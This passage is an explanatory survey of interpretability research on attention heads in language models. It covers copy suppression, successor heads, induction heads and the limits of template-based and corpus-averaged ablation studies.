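Copy suppression explained 82% of head 10.7's net effect on prediction loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted the size of every change so that helpful and harmful effects couldn't cancel. The same kinds of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 still had the highest score, but its 76.9% is weaker evidence than it would be if the other heads had scored near zero.

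The description is also incomplete. The head often suppresses related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", and McDougall and colleagues can't predict exactly when it will act or how strongly.

### Successor heads and their other roles

Some heads do several unrelated things. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified heads that move one step along a familiar sequence, from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2". The researchers tested each head by passing single tokens through the model's first MLP block and then through the head's weights. A head succeeded on "Monday" if it gave "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. It qualified if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens from eight sets, including numbers, months and letters. Such heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

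Gould and colleagues then tested head 12.0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 random passages from The Pile, the model's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average and checked whether the prediction got worse.

Where the head had helped, moving to the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. Another 28.7% fitted none of the researchers' categories. The remaining third came from three other behaviours:

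- completing acronyms, as when "MT" follows "Microsoft Test Manager ("
- copying an earlier token
- predicting a later item in a sequence that isn't the next one, such as "third" after "first"

These shares are approximate, because the researchers categorized cases by which tokens the head attended to and which token came next, and a case could fit a category by coincidence. The 38.2% is a share of the improvement in cases where the head helped, so it isn't comparable with McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% for copy suppression, which covers both helpful and harmful effects.

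### Acting as described and doing only that

Gould and colleagues' results support the claim that head 12.0 moves to the next item when a sequence is present, but contradict the claim that it does nothing else. Disabling the head to stop a model from continuing numbered lists would probably also make the model worse at acronyms.

Experiments on templates can show only that a component acts as described on prompts that require that behavior. An IOI dataset contains no acronyms, so testing a head on it couldn't show that the head also completes them. Tests on selected natural text have the same limit. For example, the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT depended on the corpus.

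In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found small groups of induction heads using sequences of random tokens in which a pair of tokens, A B, appears early and A appears again at the end. Xu then ablated these heads on OpenWebText, measuring only predictions where the next token had already appeared in the passage. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, this worsened those predictions several times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore matter for repetition in ordinary text as well as in random sequences. But Xu tested only positions where repetition could help, so the results don't show what else the heads do.

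*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a later study of suppression, also uses only name templates. In each of three Pythia models, it identifies the head whose ablation most weakens the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. From the last token, these heads put between 34% and 93% of their attention on the second mention of the repeated name. It's unclear whether they also suppress repeated words in other text.

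Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to naming heads after the tasks used to find them, partly because one head can have several functions. They propose describing a head by the directions its weights respond to, and comparing heads by how similar those directions are. This doesn't require choosing a template, because the weights are the same on every prompt.

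However, researchers can't tell from the weights alone how often a head uses each direction, so they still need to check their predictions on text. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 10.7. They calculated from the weights that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would make it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. In OpenWebText, this happened in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

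Averaging over a whole corpus has the opposite weakness to selecting passages, because it can make a specialized head look unimportant. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far they depart from their average behaviour. On natural text, induction heads fall in the bottom third, since the repetition that triggers them is rare. On repeated text, four of them show the largest increases in the model. A corpus study could account for this by reporting a head's effect separately for passages with and without its supposed trigger. A large effect without the trigger would suggest that the head has another function.
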